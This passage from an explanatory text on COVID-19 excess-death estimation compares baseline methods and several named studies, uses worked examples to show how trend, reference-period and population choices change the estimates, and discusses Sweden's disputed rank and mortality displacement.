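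The corrected figure of 122,000 is also disputed. In the same collection, the statistician Christoph Rothe calls the calculation ad hoc and prefers two lower estimates, about 70,000 from the German statistical office and about 35,000 from De Nicola, Kauermann and Höhle. A straight line through 2015–2019 still starts in a year with many deaths and ends in one with few, so it probably rises too slowly, and 122,000 is probably too high. De Nicola and Kauermann's approach allows for ageing but not for falling death rates, so 35,000 may well be too low. Karlinsky and Kobak also used a straight line through 2015–2019, but their figure is 37,000 lower than WHO's corrected one. They subtracted deaths from the August 2020 heat wave, which WHO did not, but this may explain only part of the gap.

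Msemburi and colleagues changed the trend to a straight line only for Germany and Sweden. They kept splines for most other countries, but acknowledged that splines can be sensitive to the last year before the pandemic and promised to compare alternatives before the next round. WHO published revised estimates in May 2023 and planned another revision after consulting countries in 2024, according to its *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025). The University of Washington thesis *Statistical Methods for Excess Mortality Estimation with Variable Data Availability and Completeness* (2025) extends the model to individual age groups and sexes, using straight-line trends in the logarithm of the death rate.

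### Ferenci's simulated Germany

Ferenci wanted to know whether splines are unsuitable for baselines in general or whether WHO had simply used a bad version. He generated weekly deaths from a rule whose numbers he took from German data for 2000 to 2019:

log of expected deaths = long-term trend + seasonal wave + occasional peaks

The trend is a quadratic curve that falls until about 2003 and then rises at a growing rate. The wave raises deaths by about 7% in winter and lowers them by about as much in summer. In 45% of years, chosen at random, an extra winter peak represents influenza and raises deaths by 12% to 39% at its height. In 40% of years, a shorter summer peak represents a heat wave and raises deaths by 11% to 27% at its height. The computer then draws each week's count from a negative binomial distribution around the expected number.

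Every simulated series ran from 2000 to 2023. Ferenci fitted four methods to the deaths up to 2019 and compared their predictions for 2020 to 2023 with the simulated deaths. The methods were an average, a straight line, WHO's spline, and the model by Acosta and Irizarry, which uses a different spline. He varied the first year of the reference period, from 2000 to 2015 (or to 2019 for the average), and how much the splines could bend. He repeated the comparison 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

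For the average and the straight line, an early start gave stable predictions with a large bias. A late start reduced the bias but made the predictions more erratic. The table below shows this for the straight line, using Ferenci's German trend and assuming that each year's deaths deviate independently from that trend by 1.5%. Bias and random error are for the average prediction for 2020–2023, as a percentage of expected deaths, and the last column is the square root of the sum of their squares.

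| Reference period | Bias | Random error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2019 | −4.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| 2005–2019 | −2.9% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | −1.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 2015–2019 | −0.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

A line that starts in 2000 includes the years when deaths were falling, so it rises too slowly. One that starts in 2015 follows the recent increase well but depends heavily on five particular years. Under these assumptions, a ten-year line has the lowest combined error. If the yearly deviations were 1% instead of 1.5%, the line starting in 2015 would have the lowest. The best starting year depends on how sharply the trend bends and how much deaths fluctuate around it, and analysts know neither exactly.

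Flexibility mattered even more for the splines. In WHO's method, a setting called k limits how many terms can shape the trend. The more terms Ferenci allowed, the worse the predictions became. He found the method acceptable only with a k of 5 or less and a reference period starting before 2015. In the scenario based on Germany, a k of 3 was best. The predictions were very poor with a k of 10, the software's default, and a reference period starting in 2015.

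Ferenci assumes that WHO probably used this default. That can't be quite right for the model Knutson and colleagues describe, because a curve through five yearly levels can't have more than five free terms. Ferenci's spline follows the calendar date rather than the year, so it can also bend within a year. His simulation is good evidence that a very flexible spline fails with five years of data, but WHO's version may have performed better than the simulation suggests.

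Acosta and Irizarry's model depended much less on the starting year. It switches to a straight line for short series, which avoids the problem WHO had. Its default of one bend point for every seven years worked well, while one for every four years was too flexible. WHO's spline, with a suitable k, did slightly better when the reference period was long.

Ferenci repeated the comparison with three other trends: constant deaths, a steady percentage decline, and a rise that turned into a fall around 2013. For each trend, the table gives every method's mean squared error at its best settings, divided by the lowest error for that trend.

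| Method | Constant | Steady decline | German trend | Rise, then fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 13.67 | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Straight line | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Acosta and Irizarry | 1.22 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| WHO's spline | 1.46 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 1.01 |

No method was best for every trend. The average had the lowest error for two trends, once because deaths were constant and once by a margin of less than 1%, but its error was far above the lowest when deaths declined steadily. Acosta and Irizarry's model never had the lowest error, but its error was never more than 22% above the lowest, which makes it attractive when the true trend is unknown.

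These figures make all four methods look better than they would in practice, because Ferenci could pick the best settings for each trend after seeing the answers. An analyst in 2020 had to choose a starting year without knowing them. Across all the settings he tried, Ferenci considers the average almost always the worst choice, apart from splines with very badly chosen settings. He concludes that splines can produce good baselines if they are stiff enough, and that no single method or setting suits every country. His main practical advice is to plot the earlier deaths, the fitted curve and the projection before trusting any result. For Germany, such a plot would probably have revealed WHO's error at once. Because judging a plot is subjective, he also suggests choosing settings by testing them on earlier years, which is more objective.

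### The assumed world

In all four of Ferenci's scenarios, the same rule generates deaths up to 2019 and from 2020 to 2023. The trend can change direction, but only along the same smooth curve. Like a backtest, the simulation therefore cannot test whether the earlier pattern would have continued. A method that did well in the simulation could still be wrong about Germany in 2021 if, for example, death rates there had been about to fall faster.

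The rule also determines which methods can do well. In Ferenci's simulation, influenza peaks occur independently of each other, so a mild winter has no effect on the following spring or the next winter. Rizzi and Vaupel's method, which uses the months just before the outbreak, could therefore gain little from those months. A simulation could link a mild winter to deaths in the following spring, but its designer would need evidence from real deaths to decide whether a mild winter raises or lowers them.

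The simulated Germany also has no age structure or population, only a total number of deaths, so the simulation can't measure how much methods based on death rates at each age gain from that information. Ferenci acknowledges this, and also that he tested only central estimates. His results therefore don't show whether the methods' 95% ranges are wide enough, although the range was one of the problems with WHO's estimate.

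Ferenci describes backtests as guaranteed to be realistic but limited to the history that happened. Simulations have different weaknesses, so a result that appears in both kinds of test deserves more trust. Ferenci's simulations and the backtests by Leger and colleagues both showed the danger of too much flexibility. In those backtests, smooth trends did better with ten years of data than with five, which agrees with Ferenci's view that splines need enough years of data.

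### Four methods over longer projections

In a 2026 tutorial for researchers, Rountree and colleagues compare four methods. Ferenci had also tested two of them, WHO's model and Acosta and Irizarry's. The third, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, combines six models of expected deaths and weights them according to their errors on withheld data. The fourth is by *The Economist*. It predicts excess deaths directly from other information about a country, using gradient boosting, a machine-learning technique that adds up many small decision trees. Knutson and colleagues explain that where death counts exist, *The Economist* subtracts a straight-line baseline like Karlinsky and Kobak's.

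Rountree and colleagues applied the methods to the United States in 2022–2024 and to simulated deaths, with three scenarios and three lengths of projection. The estimates and their accuracy varied widely with the reference period, the length of the projection, the additional variables and the settings of each method. The American results can show only how far the methods disagree, because nobody knows the true excess for those years. The evidence on accuracy comes from the simulation, whose three scenarios cover few of the ways deaths could have developed.

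They advise particular caution when the reference period lies more than five years before the period of interest. A baseline for late 2024 built on 2015–2019 is close to that limit counting from the end of the reference period, and well past it counting from the middle. Even a correct straight-line model gives much less certain estimates that far from the reference period. In the earlier example with a yearly standard deviation of 1,500 deaths, the standard error of the expected number is about 1,570 for 2020, 2,460 for 2022 and 3,390 for 2024. These figures don't account for changes in the trend itself, which become more likely with every year.

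Rountree and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods, comparing the results and testing how much they depend on the settings chosen. They also call for more detailed simulations and shared datasets for testing methods. Using several methods would have raised doubts about the first German estimate, since a straight-line baseline like Karlinsky and Kobak's gave a much lower figure. It helps less if all the methods extrapolate from the same five unusual years.

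## Recalculating excess deaths under many baselines

When methods disagree, analysts can trace the disagreement with a sensitivity analysis. They keep the observed deaths fixed, change one choice in the baseline, such as the reference period, and recalculate the excess, so any change in the result comes from that choice. This shows how much each choice matters, but not which option is right. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) writes in *Excess deaths* (2024) that there is no single "true" measure of excess deaths. In potential-outcome terms there is a true number, but recalculation cannot reveal it.

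### One choice at a time in 26 countries

Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, recalculated excess mortality in 2020 for 26 countries and regions. They varied four choices:

- the measure of mortality (crude or age-standardised death rates)
- the reference period (2010–2019, 2015–2019 or 2017–2019)
- the time unit (weeks or months)
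- the method

The methods were a plain average for each week, the same average with one linear trend added, a Serfling-type wave with a linear trend, and a separate trend line for each week. All combinations would have made 48 scenarios, of which they ran 16. For example, they tested the three reference periods only with the weekly average plus one linear trend.

Whether a baseline included a trend affected the estimates much more than how it included one. The three methods with a trend gave similar results in every country. With age-standardised rates, the plain average, which has no trend, gave a lower excess than these methods in every country, by 26 deaths per 100,000 people in New Zealand and about 130 in Lithuania. Lithuania's excess was nearly four times as high with a trend, which implies roughly 175 deaths per 100,000 instead of 45.

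With crude death rates, using the plain average as the baseline raised the estimated excess in Italy, Poland and the United States and lowered it in Sweden, Norway and Israel. The average is too low where ageing was pushing the crude rate up, and too high where the rate was falling.

The choice between crude and standardised rates was the other large influence on the estimates. With a plain average as the baseline, it changed the excess by more than 100 deaths per 100,000 people in Italy and South Korea. When the method included a trend, the difference shrank to about 45 in Italy and almost vanished in Hungary, Finland and Scotland. Italy's remaining difference reflects what the two rates measure rather than uncertainty about the baseline, so both can be correct. The crude rate describes the loss in Italy's actual population, and the standardised rate describes what the loss would have been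 with a standard age structure. The crude figure is larger because Italy has one of the oldest populations in the world.

The choice of reference period changed the estimated excess by 0.1 to 55 deaths per 100,000 people. In the second invented country, with about 955 expected deaths per 100,000 in 2020, a change of 55 would be nearly 6% of that total. Longer periods gave a lower excess in most countries, but the direction depended on when death rates had fallen fastest. In Belgium they fell faster after 2015, so the ten-year baseline declined too slowly to match recent years, and the excess was 20% lower than with 2017–2019. In Poland they fell faster over the whole decade than over 2015–2019, so the ten-year period gave a higher excess. Using monthly instead of weekly data changed the annual excess by at most 3.5 deaths per 100,000.

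Most pairs of scenarios ranked countries similarly, with rank correlations above 0.9. Rankings agreed least when one scenario in the pair used the plain average. Adding a trend to the age-standardised average moved Lithuania from eleventh place to first and Slovakia from fifteenth to tenth. Italy came first when the methods with a trend used crude rates instead of age-standardised ones. Nepomuceno and colleagues recommend comparing countries using age-standardised rates, a method with a trend, and a reference period long enough to show a stable trend. They add that finding the best model would require testing predictions, which they did not attempt.

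### Every reference period from 2009 to 2019

Some researchers calculate excess deaths under every option instead of choosing one, an approach called multiverse analysis. Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2022), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, applied it to the reference period in 33 high-income countries. They used every run of consecutive years from 2009 to 2019, from single years to all 11, which gives 66 reference periods. For each period, they averaged the death rates in five age groups, without projecting any trend, and multiplied each average by that group's population in the pandemic years.

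The table gives the results for six countries, with the fall in age-adjusted mortality before the pandemic in percentage points.

| Country | Fall in mortality, 2009–10 to 2018–19 | Average P-score, 2020–21 | Lowest to highest P-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.6 | 16.6% | 14.3% to 18.7% |
| Germany | 6.7 | 1.0% | −4.4% to 4.5% |
| Netherlands | 8.3 | 2.5% | −2.5% to 7.8% |
| Norway | 14.1 | −9.4% | −16.1% to −1.4% |
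| Slovakia | 16.0 | 10.2% | 0.7% to 20.7% |
| South Korea | 23.4 | −13.5% | −24.5% to −1.1% |

The range of estimates is wider for countries where mortality had fallen more. In the United States, death rates had barely changed, so it made little difference which years went into the average. In South Korea, where death rates had fallen, a baseline from 2009 gives far more expected deaths than one from 2019. The width of these ranges therefore mostly reflects the trend that the baselines leave out.

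The countries' ranking varied much less than the percentages. The United States had the highest excess under 49 of the 66 baselines and the second highest under 16, and South Korea had the lowest under 58. Eastern European and Balkan countries were consistently near the top, and Australia, New Zealand and the Scandinavian countries near the bottom.

Giving all 66 baselines equal weight is hard to justify, because only 11 include 2019 and 21 use no data later than 2014. The midpoint of the reference period is on average 2014, six and a half years before the middle of 2020–21. If death rates at every age were falling by 1% a year, the typical baseline would be almost 7% too high, and a country with a true excess of 5% would appear to have a deficit of about 1.6%.

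Levitt and colleagues concede that nobody should rely on 2009 alone to estimate excess deaths in 2021. But they argue that any narrower selection of baseline years would be subjective, since published studies have used anything from one year to more than a decade. They also distrust built-in trends, because death rates may not keep falling, and a model that projects a steep fall will show excess deaths even in a country that had a good year. That is a fair warning about steep projections, but a flat baseline has its own assumption, that mortality would have risen back to the average of earlier years. In the test of nine models in 20 European countries, the average death rate overpredicted deaths the most.

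Levitt and colleagues also averaged the pandemic years with the years just before. Slovakia's excess dropped from 20.7% for 2021 alone to 2.0% for 2018–2021. They suggest that such drops occur where the people who died had little time left to live. But averaging one very bad year with ordinary ones lowers the figure regardless of who died, so the drop is weak evidence for that explanation.

### Five methods for England

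The choice of baseline made little difference to estimates of excess deaths in England and Wales in the spring of 2020. *Thoughts on Estimating Excess Mortality from COVID-19*, from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, compares three baselines for the first wave, when 168,396 people died from all causes. A five-year average gives 58,711 excess deaths, a linear model 55,587, and a seasonal wave with a trend 55,868. The P-scores range from 49% to 54%.

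*Methods for modelling excess mortality across England during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) compares five methods' estimates for March 2020 to March 2021. A five-year average and a quasi-Poisson model that adjusts for population size both count deaths by date of registration. The other three count deaths by date of death. They are a Poisson model that doesn't adjust for population size, EuroMOMO's model, and a synthetic control model, which estimates expected deaths from a weighted combination of comparison series.

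The five estimates were "strikingly similar" in the first wave and further apart in the second. The second wave came in winter, and methods that adjusted for the missing influenza and other winter infections gave a higher excess than those that did not. Part of the gap between the English estimates therefore comes from measuring excess against different counterfactuals, the issue on which Karlinsky and Kobak disagreed with their reviewers. The methods also differed in their population figures, seasonal patterns and trends.

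Comparisons within the UK depended less on the choice of baseline. *A comparison of excess deaths by UK country and region* used both a five-year average and a projected trend and found broadly consistent results, with London clearly the worst affected in the first wave.

In 2024 ONS replaced its five-year average with a method that accounts for trends in population size, ageing and mortality rates. The Government Actuary's Department (GAD), which reviewed the new method, compares the results in *Estimating excess deaths new methodology*. The new method lowered the estimate of UK excess deaths in 2020 from 84,064 to 76,412, a reduction of 9%, and the estimate for 2023 from 31,442 to 10,994, a reduction of 65%. The percentage reduction was larger in 2023 because the old average had fallen further behind an ageing population and the excess itself was smaller.

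### Sweden's rank and the low deaths of 2019

Sweden kept most schools open and relied largely on voluntary measures, and people cited its death toll in arguments about lockdowns. *The New York Times* called its approach "the world's cautionary tale", according to the Cato Institute's *Sweden during pandemic*. By contrast, the directors of the US National Institutes of Health wrote in 2026 that Sweden "was the best in the world at protecting human life", because it had the lowest age-adjusted excess deaths from March 2020 to December 2024.

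In *Excess mortality or excessive assumptions?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski examines the graph behind this claim. Its baseline was the average death rate of 2017–2019, held constant for five years. Swedish mortality had been falling and was especially low in 2019, so this average was well above the most recent level, and Sweden's excess came out clearly negative. Kucharski asks whether it is plausible that more Swedes would have died without the pandemic. A negative excess is believable for New Zealand in 2020 and 2021, but much less so for a country with large waves of COVID-19 deaths.

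When Kucharski fitted a straight line to the same three years in each country, Sweden's excess became positive and higher than its comparators'. A line through 2018 and 2019 alone made Sweden look worse than the United States. A line through 2013–2015 gave New Zealand the highest excess of the three countries and the United States the lowest. He uses these lines to show how easily an analyst could pick a ranking, and calls the last period arbitrary and unjustified.

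An invented example shows how one low year can have this effect. Suppose a country's age-standardised death rate is 900 per 100,000 in 2017 and falls by 10 each year, except that a mild influenza season lowers the 2019 rate from 880 to 850. The yearly rates from 2020 to 2024 add up to 4,300.

| Baseline | Expected rate in 2020 | Expected rate in 2024 | Expected total, 2020–2024 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
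| Average of 2017–2019 | 880 | 880 | 4,400 | −100 |
| Line through 2017–2019 | 830 | 730 | 3,900 | 400 |
| Underlying trend | 870 | 830 | 4,250 | 50 |

The low figure for 2019 reduces the average by only 10, but it makes the three-year line fall by 25 a year instead of 10, so by 2024 the line is 100 below the underlying trend. A line through only 2018 and 2019 would fall by 40 a year. The true excess is 50, which the average far underestimates and the three-year line far overestimates.

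Kucharski also fitted a flexible curve to a longer series of Swedish data and found that the most reasonable expectation was a nearly straight decline. With only 2015–2019 data, the decline was steeper and the excess higher. He concludes that the low 2019 figure makes it nearly impossible to compare Sweden reliably with other countries.

In *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Forthun, Madsen and colleagues (2024) used data from 2010 to 2019 to project weekly death rates with three time-series models. They averaged the projections with equal weights and standardised all four countries to Denmark's 2020 age and sex structure. The table shows excess deaths per 100,000 people, with 95% prediction intervals.

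| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 (−38 to 40) | 33 (−5 to 71) | 52 (14 to 90) | 86 (−17 to 190) |
| Sweden | 75 (29 to 122) | 17 (−28 to 62) | 25 (−20 to 70) | 117 (−6 to 240) |
| Norway | 6 (−35 to 47) | 27 (−13 to 67) | 88 (48 to 128) | 121 (0 to 242) |
| Finland | 15 (−34 to 65) | 45 (−3 to 93) | 130 (83 to 177) | 190 (59 to 321) |

Sweden had by far the highest excess in 2020 and the lowest in 2021 and 2022. Over the three years it was level with Norway, and the intervals are too wide to rank the four countries confidently. Shortening the reference period to 2015–2019 lowered the excess in all four. Nepomuceno and colleagues found the reverse in most of the countries they studied, so a longer reference period does not consistently raise or lower the estimate. *The aftermath of COVID-19*, which compares deaths with those of 2015–2019, also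 puts Sweden, Norway and Denmark at similar levels over the three years and Finland at about twice that level.

In 2026 the American commentary site OutKick published *The Lockdown Disaster*, which presents a "massive European study" as a vindication of Sweden. The figures come from *The Swedish COVID-19 approach*, a short article published in July 2023 by Björkman, Gisslén and colleagues. They took excess deaths for 42 European countries from public websites, mainly Our World in Data, and did not calculate baselines of their own. From 2020 to 2022 Sweden had 158 excess deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, the sixth-lowest figure among the 42 countries, against a median of 351. Norway (129) and Denmark (97) had fewer than Sweden, and Finland (228) had more.

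Sweden's excess was probably low by European standards. Björkman and colleagues put it at less than half the European median, and in the Nordic estimates it was close to Norway's over three years. Some of the deaths in 2020 may also have been postponed from 2019, a mild year. If so, Sweden's true excess was smaller than trend baselines suggest, though postponement can explain no more deaths than the shortfall in 2019.

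The claim that Sweden had the lowest excess in the world is much weaker. It needs a baseline that ignores the decline in Swedish mortality for five years after 2019. Even with baselines of that kind, Levitt and colleagues found a lower average excess for 2020–21 in South Korea, Australia, Norway, New Zealand, Denmark and Iceland than in Sweden. Having the lowest excess would not have shown that Sweden's policy worked either, because the baseline removes both the virus and the response to it. Björkman and colleagues acknowledge that unknown factors other than policy may explain their results.

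### Findings that hold under most baselines

Large differences between countries usually remain when the baseline changes. Kontis and colleagues compared their results with those of the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* and found that countries mostly stayed in the same group of low, medium or high excess. Estimates for individual countries varied more. For Spain, Kontis and colleagues estimated about 76,100 excess deaths, the *Financial Times* 81,300, and two models by *The Economist* 86,300 and 89,600. For Denmark, the estimate by Kontis and colleagues was about twice that of the *Financial Times*.

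It is often less certain whether a country had excess deaths than which group it belongs to. Levitt and colleagues found that 22 of the 33 countries had a positive excess for 2020–21 under some baselines and a negative one under others. Only Hungary, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia and the United States had a positive excess under all 66 baselines.

Differences between similar countries can also vary less from one estimate to another than the figures for each country. For Sweden in 2020, Levitt and colleagues' average P-score is −2.2%, while the estimate by Forthun and colleagues works out at 9.1%, so only the second shows excess deaths. Yet Sweden is well above its three neighbours in both, by 4 to 8 percentage points in the first and 7 to 9 in the second. If mortality was falling at a similar pace in all four countries, much of the error from leaving out the trend cancels in the comparison.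 Death certificates support the same conclusion without any baseline. *Mortality in Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* found 2.9 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 person-weeks in Sweden and 0.3 in Norway.

The finding that Sweden did worse than its neighbours in 2020 is therefore solid, but its rank among them over three years is uncertain because the gaps are small and depend on the baseline. *Epidemiological outcomes and policy implementation in the Nordic countries* likewise concludes that Sweden does not seem to have fared appreciably worse in the long run, and notes that assessments of excess mortality differ on this.

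### Why a range across models is not a probability interval

The range between the lowest and highest results of a sensitivity analysis has no stated probability of containing the true number of excess deaths, because it depends on which baselines the analyst chose to include. A 95% prediction interval does have a stated probability, provided the model is right.

For Sweden in 2020–21, the 66 baselines used by Levitt and colleagues give P-scores from −12.5% to 4.2%. Forthun and colleagues' estimates for the same two years amount to 5.7%, and WHO's corrected figure of 13,400 excess deaths is equivalent to about 7.5%. Both are above the range because their baselines include a trend and none of the 66 baselines does. For Norway, all 66 baselines give a negative excess, but Forthun and colleagues estimate a small positive one.

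If 60 of 66 baselines gave a negative excess, that would not mean the true excess had a 60 in 66 chance of being negative. Many of the reference periods overlap almost completely. For example, 2009–2019 and 2010–2019 share ten years of data, so counting both counts that evidence twice. An analyst could also change the proportion by starting in 2005 instead of 2009, which would add dozens of older baselines.

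A narrow range can also mislead. The American range of 14.3% to 18.7% is narrow because earlier death rates were nearly flat. It does not account for the possibility that, without the pandemic, 2020 would have had an unusually severe or mild influenza season, or that the trend would have changed. Forthun and colleagues based their intervals on their models' errors in earlier years. Those intervals are closer to statements of probability, as long as errors in the pandemic years would have been the same size.

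Each result in a sensitivity analysis is best read with its assumption. If Swedish death rates would have stayed at their 2017–2019 average without the pandemic, fewer people died from 2020 to 2022 than expected. If the rates would have kept declining as they had since 2010, deaths were about 5% higher than expected. The backtests support the second assumption more strongly.

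## Estimates for the years after 2021

Statistical offices and researchers have continued to estimate excess deaths after 2021, in some cases to the end of 2025. By then, a baseline built on data from 2015–2019 extends six years past those data. Over that time, small errors in the trend add up, and the pandemic and the response to it change how many people are alive and where they live.

### How a small error in the trend adds up

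Suppose deaths in a country would have stayed at 100,000 a year without the pandemic. An analyst's baseline is correct for 2019 but then falls by 0.5% a year.

| Year | Baseline | Shortfall that year | Total shortfall since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 99,500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2021 | 99,003 | 997 | 1,497 |
| 2022 | 98,507 | 1,493 | 2,990 |
| 2023 | 98,015 | 1,985 | 4,975 |
| 2024 | 97,525 | 2,475 | 7,450 |

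The error in the fifth year is about five times the error in the first. The error in the five-year total is about 15 times the first year's error, because the yearly errors add up (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15). If the true excess over the five years was 10,000 deaths, or 2%, the analyst would report 17,450, or 3.5%.

An estimated trend can easily be wrong by half a percentage point per year. If yearly deaths deviate from their trend by 1.5%, the slope of a line through five years of data has a standard error of 1.5 / √10, or 0.47 percentage points. Ten years of data reduce this to 0.17 points, provided the trend was the same throughout. Even a perfectly estimated trend can change later, which is partly why Rountree and colleagues advise caution beyond five years.

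In *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) projected death rates from 2015–2019 forward to 2024 in 34 countries. They gave each age group and sex its own trend, a constant percentage change per year. For Australia they found a decline of 2.1% a year, which puts the expected death rate for 2024 about 10% below that of 2019. The actual death rate in 2024 exceeded the expected rate by 39 per 100,000 people, or roughly 6%. If the underlying decline had been 1.6% a year, the excess would be about 22 per 100,000.

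Chen and colleagues conclude that most European countries had not returned to their earlier mortality trends by 2024. They may be right, but many of these countries had unusually many deaths in 2015 and unusually few in 2019, so a trend line through those years probably falls too steeply. By 2024, that alone could produce an apparent excess.

### Deaths brought forward

Mortality displacement would be a problem even with a perfect baseline. Suppose the baseline of 100,000 deaths a year is correct and COVID-19 kills 10,000 people in 2020. Of these, 2,000 were so frail that they would otherwise have died in 2022, and the rest would have lived past 2022. If the virus then disappeared, 98,000 people would die in 2022, which is 2,000 fewer than the baseline.

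The baseline for 2022 should stay at 100,000, because the 2,000 frail people would have died that year without the pandemic. A forecaster predicting actual deaths in 2022 has to subtract them, because they have already died. If the forecaster also expects 3,000 new COVID-19 deaths, the forecast is 98,000 + 3,000 = 101,000.

If that forecast proves correct and the 3,000 people would otherwise have lived beyond 2022, the excess is 10,000 in 2020 and 1,000 in 2022, or 11,000 in total. This is the number of people dead by the end of 2022 who would have been alive without the pandemic. An analyst who lowered the 2022 baseline to 98,000 would get 13,000, the number of people the virus killed. That figure is also useful, but it includes 2,000 people who would have died by then anyway.

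The cumulative excess tends to shrink as the follow-up gets longer, because everyone the pandemic killed would have died eventually. A total for 2020–2025 can therefore be smaller than one for 2020–2022 even if both are correct.

*The long shadow of pandemic* (2026) contains a true forecast. In its model, fitted to data up to 2023, the pandemic's effect on death rates fades gradually. For 2024 the model gave a 90% range of 42.86 to 43.67 years for remaining life expectancy at age 35, and the actual figure was 43.58. The forecast also allows for future shocks. From 2026 onwards, more than 5% of the simulated futures include at least one shock, which lowers the bottom of the range. A baseline for a world without COVID-19 would have to leave out the pandemic's fading effect.

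Displacement is also called harvesting. Northern Italy was an early place to look for it because so many people died there in the first wave. *Was there a COVID-19 harvesting effect in Northern Italy?* compares deaths in 2020 with a machine-learning baseline.

| Period in 2020 | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February to 31 May | 126,896 | 85,310 | 41,586 |
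| June to September | 94,382 | 100,990 | −6,608 |
| October and November | 67,865 | 53,027 | 14,838 |

The summer deficit offset 16% of the excess in the first wave. In the provinces of Bergamo and Brescia, among the hardest hit, deaths in the first wave were 164% above the expected number, an excess of 10,403. Deaths there then stayed below the expected number through the summer and in October and November. The total deficit was 1,580, or 15% of the earlier excess.

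Some of these deficits probably had other causes. People were more careful after the first wave, and the researchers suggest that temporary immunity may have protected Bergamo and Brescia in the autumn. Other deaths could also have hidden displacement. Some survivors of COVID-19 may have died of its after-effects in the summer, and in most of the region the second wave would have hidden any deficit in the autumn.

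The researchers' data show that most victims would probably have survived until the end of November 2020. The researchers infer that most were relatively healthy people who did not have a short life expectancy, but the data don't support such a strong conclusion, because someone with two years to live would also have survived until then. The researchers acknowledge that displacement could take longer to appear than the few months they studied.

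Chen and colleagues followed deaths for much longer. They measured displacement as

Displacement ratio = 100 × deficit after the pandemic / excess during the pandemic

In Poland, excess deaths per 100,000 people were 159 in 2020, 278 in 2021 and 83 in 2022, a total of 520. Deaths then fell below the baseline by 39 per 100,000 in 2023 and 71 in 2024, a total of 110, or 21% of the earlier excess. This ratio was also 21% in Latvia and was 10% in Greece, and it was not statistically significant in any other country. In Denmark it was 180%, but with a range from −217% to 577%, because the excess in the denominator was so small.

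Displacement may also have occurred in the other 31 countries. Chen and colleagues calculated a ratio only where deaths fell below the baseline after the pandemic years, so new COVID-19 deaths could hide the effect. In the invented country, the virus brought forward 2,000 deaths from 2022, but that year still had an excess of 1,000. Displacement was more common in the oldest group, people aged 85 and over, where 13 countries had the required excess followed by a deficit, and the ratio was significant in 10 of them.

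The three positive results are also uncertain. Greece, Latvia and Poland are among only eight countries where Chen and colleagues found rising mortality between 2015 and 2019. If mortality would not have kept rising without the pandemic, the baselines for 2023 and 2024 are too high, and deaths would fall below them even if there were no displacement.

### Pandemic years in the reference period

Adding 2020 and later years to the reference period shortens the projection, but the expected number then includes deaths that the pandemic caused. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) made this change in July 2026 and explains it in *Excess mortality methodology* (2026). Its earlier estimates, for 2020 to 2023, compared deaths with the number expected without the pandemic. Its estimates for 2024 and 2025 compare deaths with the number expected where COVID-19 is "a persistent contributor to mortality".

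The ABS had several reasons. It considered its old reference period, 2013–2019, too distant. Mortality had also stopped following a straight line, rising sharply to a peak in 2022 and falling in 2023. COVID-19 now behaves more like influenza, which Australian baselines have always included.

The new baseline uses seven years of data to project one year ahead, with a model that Kandula and colleagues designed to withstand past periods of high COVID-19 mortality. For 2024, the seven years were 2016 to 2021 and 2023. The ABS left out 2022 because including it made expected deaths unrealistically high. It also removed individual weeks from 2020 onwards if deaths in an age group were outside the 95% range.

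*Excess mortality* (2026), which presents the ABS results, gives 186,096 deaths in 2024 against 189,304 expected, a deficit of 3,208 or 1.7%. The deficit in 2025 was 2.0%. Chen and colleagues' figure for Australia in 2024 is equivalent to an excess of more than 10,000 deaths. The two results are compatible, because Australia could well have had more deaths in 2024 than it would have had without the pandemic, but fewer than expected in a country where COVID-19 circulates. The ABS warns against comparing its new estimates with those for 2020–2023.

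The new baseline is suitable for detecting unusual mortality in 2025, but it is hard to say exactly what conditions it represents, because it includes COVID-19 deaths from ordinary weeks and excludes those from the worst waves. The excess therefore depends on a judgment about how much COVID-19 mortality to count as normal. ABS reports that making the seasonal curve more flexible changed the annual excess by at most 111 deaths, which suggests that the estimate is not very sensitive to the shape of that curve. This check does not cover the choice of years, and a baseline that included all of 2022 would have given a larger deficit.

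### Actual and counterfactual populations

Most baselines for later years are death rates multiplied by a population, and the pandemic changed populations too. New Zealand's population had been growing by almost 2% a year, mainly through migration, until the border closed in March 2020 and growth nearly stopped.

An invented country of 5 million people shows how this affects a baseline. It has 4.2 million people under 65, of whom 1.5 per 1,000 die each year, and 800,000 people aged 65 or over, of whom 35 per 1,000 die, for a total of 34,300 deaths a year. Both groups have been growing by 2% a year, and death rates at each age are constant. When the border closes, the younger group stops growing because its growth came from migrants, while the older group continues to grow by 2% a year as residents age.

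| Baseline | Expected deaths in the third year |
|---|---|
| Earlier rise in deaths, continued | 36,400 |
| Earlier death rate at each age × actual population | 36,010 |
| Earlier crude death rate × actual population | 34,640 |

The country would have registered 36,400 deaths with an open border. That number includes about 390 deaths among 257,000 younger people who never arrived. The border closure did not save those 390 lives, since most of these people lived elsewhere, and some died there. To find out whether residents died in unusual numbers, analysts should use 36,010, which excludes those deaths.

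Using the crude death rate gives the wrong answer to both questions. It means assuming that the missing migrants had an average risk of death, but they were young, so the baseline comes out almost 4% too low. Adjusting for total population but not for age is worse here than not adjusting for population at all.

The baseline population should include people whom the pandemic killed, but not migrants who stayed away. An analyst who uses the actual population instead partly adjusts the baseline for displacement without intending to. In the earlier example, COVID-19 killed 10,000 people in 2020, 2,000 of whom would otherwise have died in 2022. If people of their age die at an average rate of 12% a year, leaving them out lowers the 2022 baseline by 1,200 deaths, and the deficit appears to be 800 instead of 2,000.

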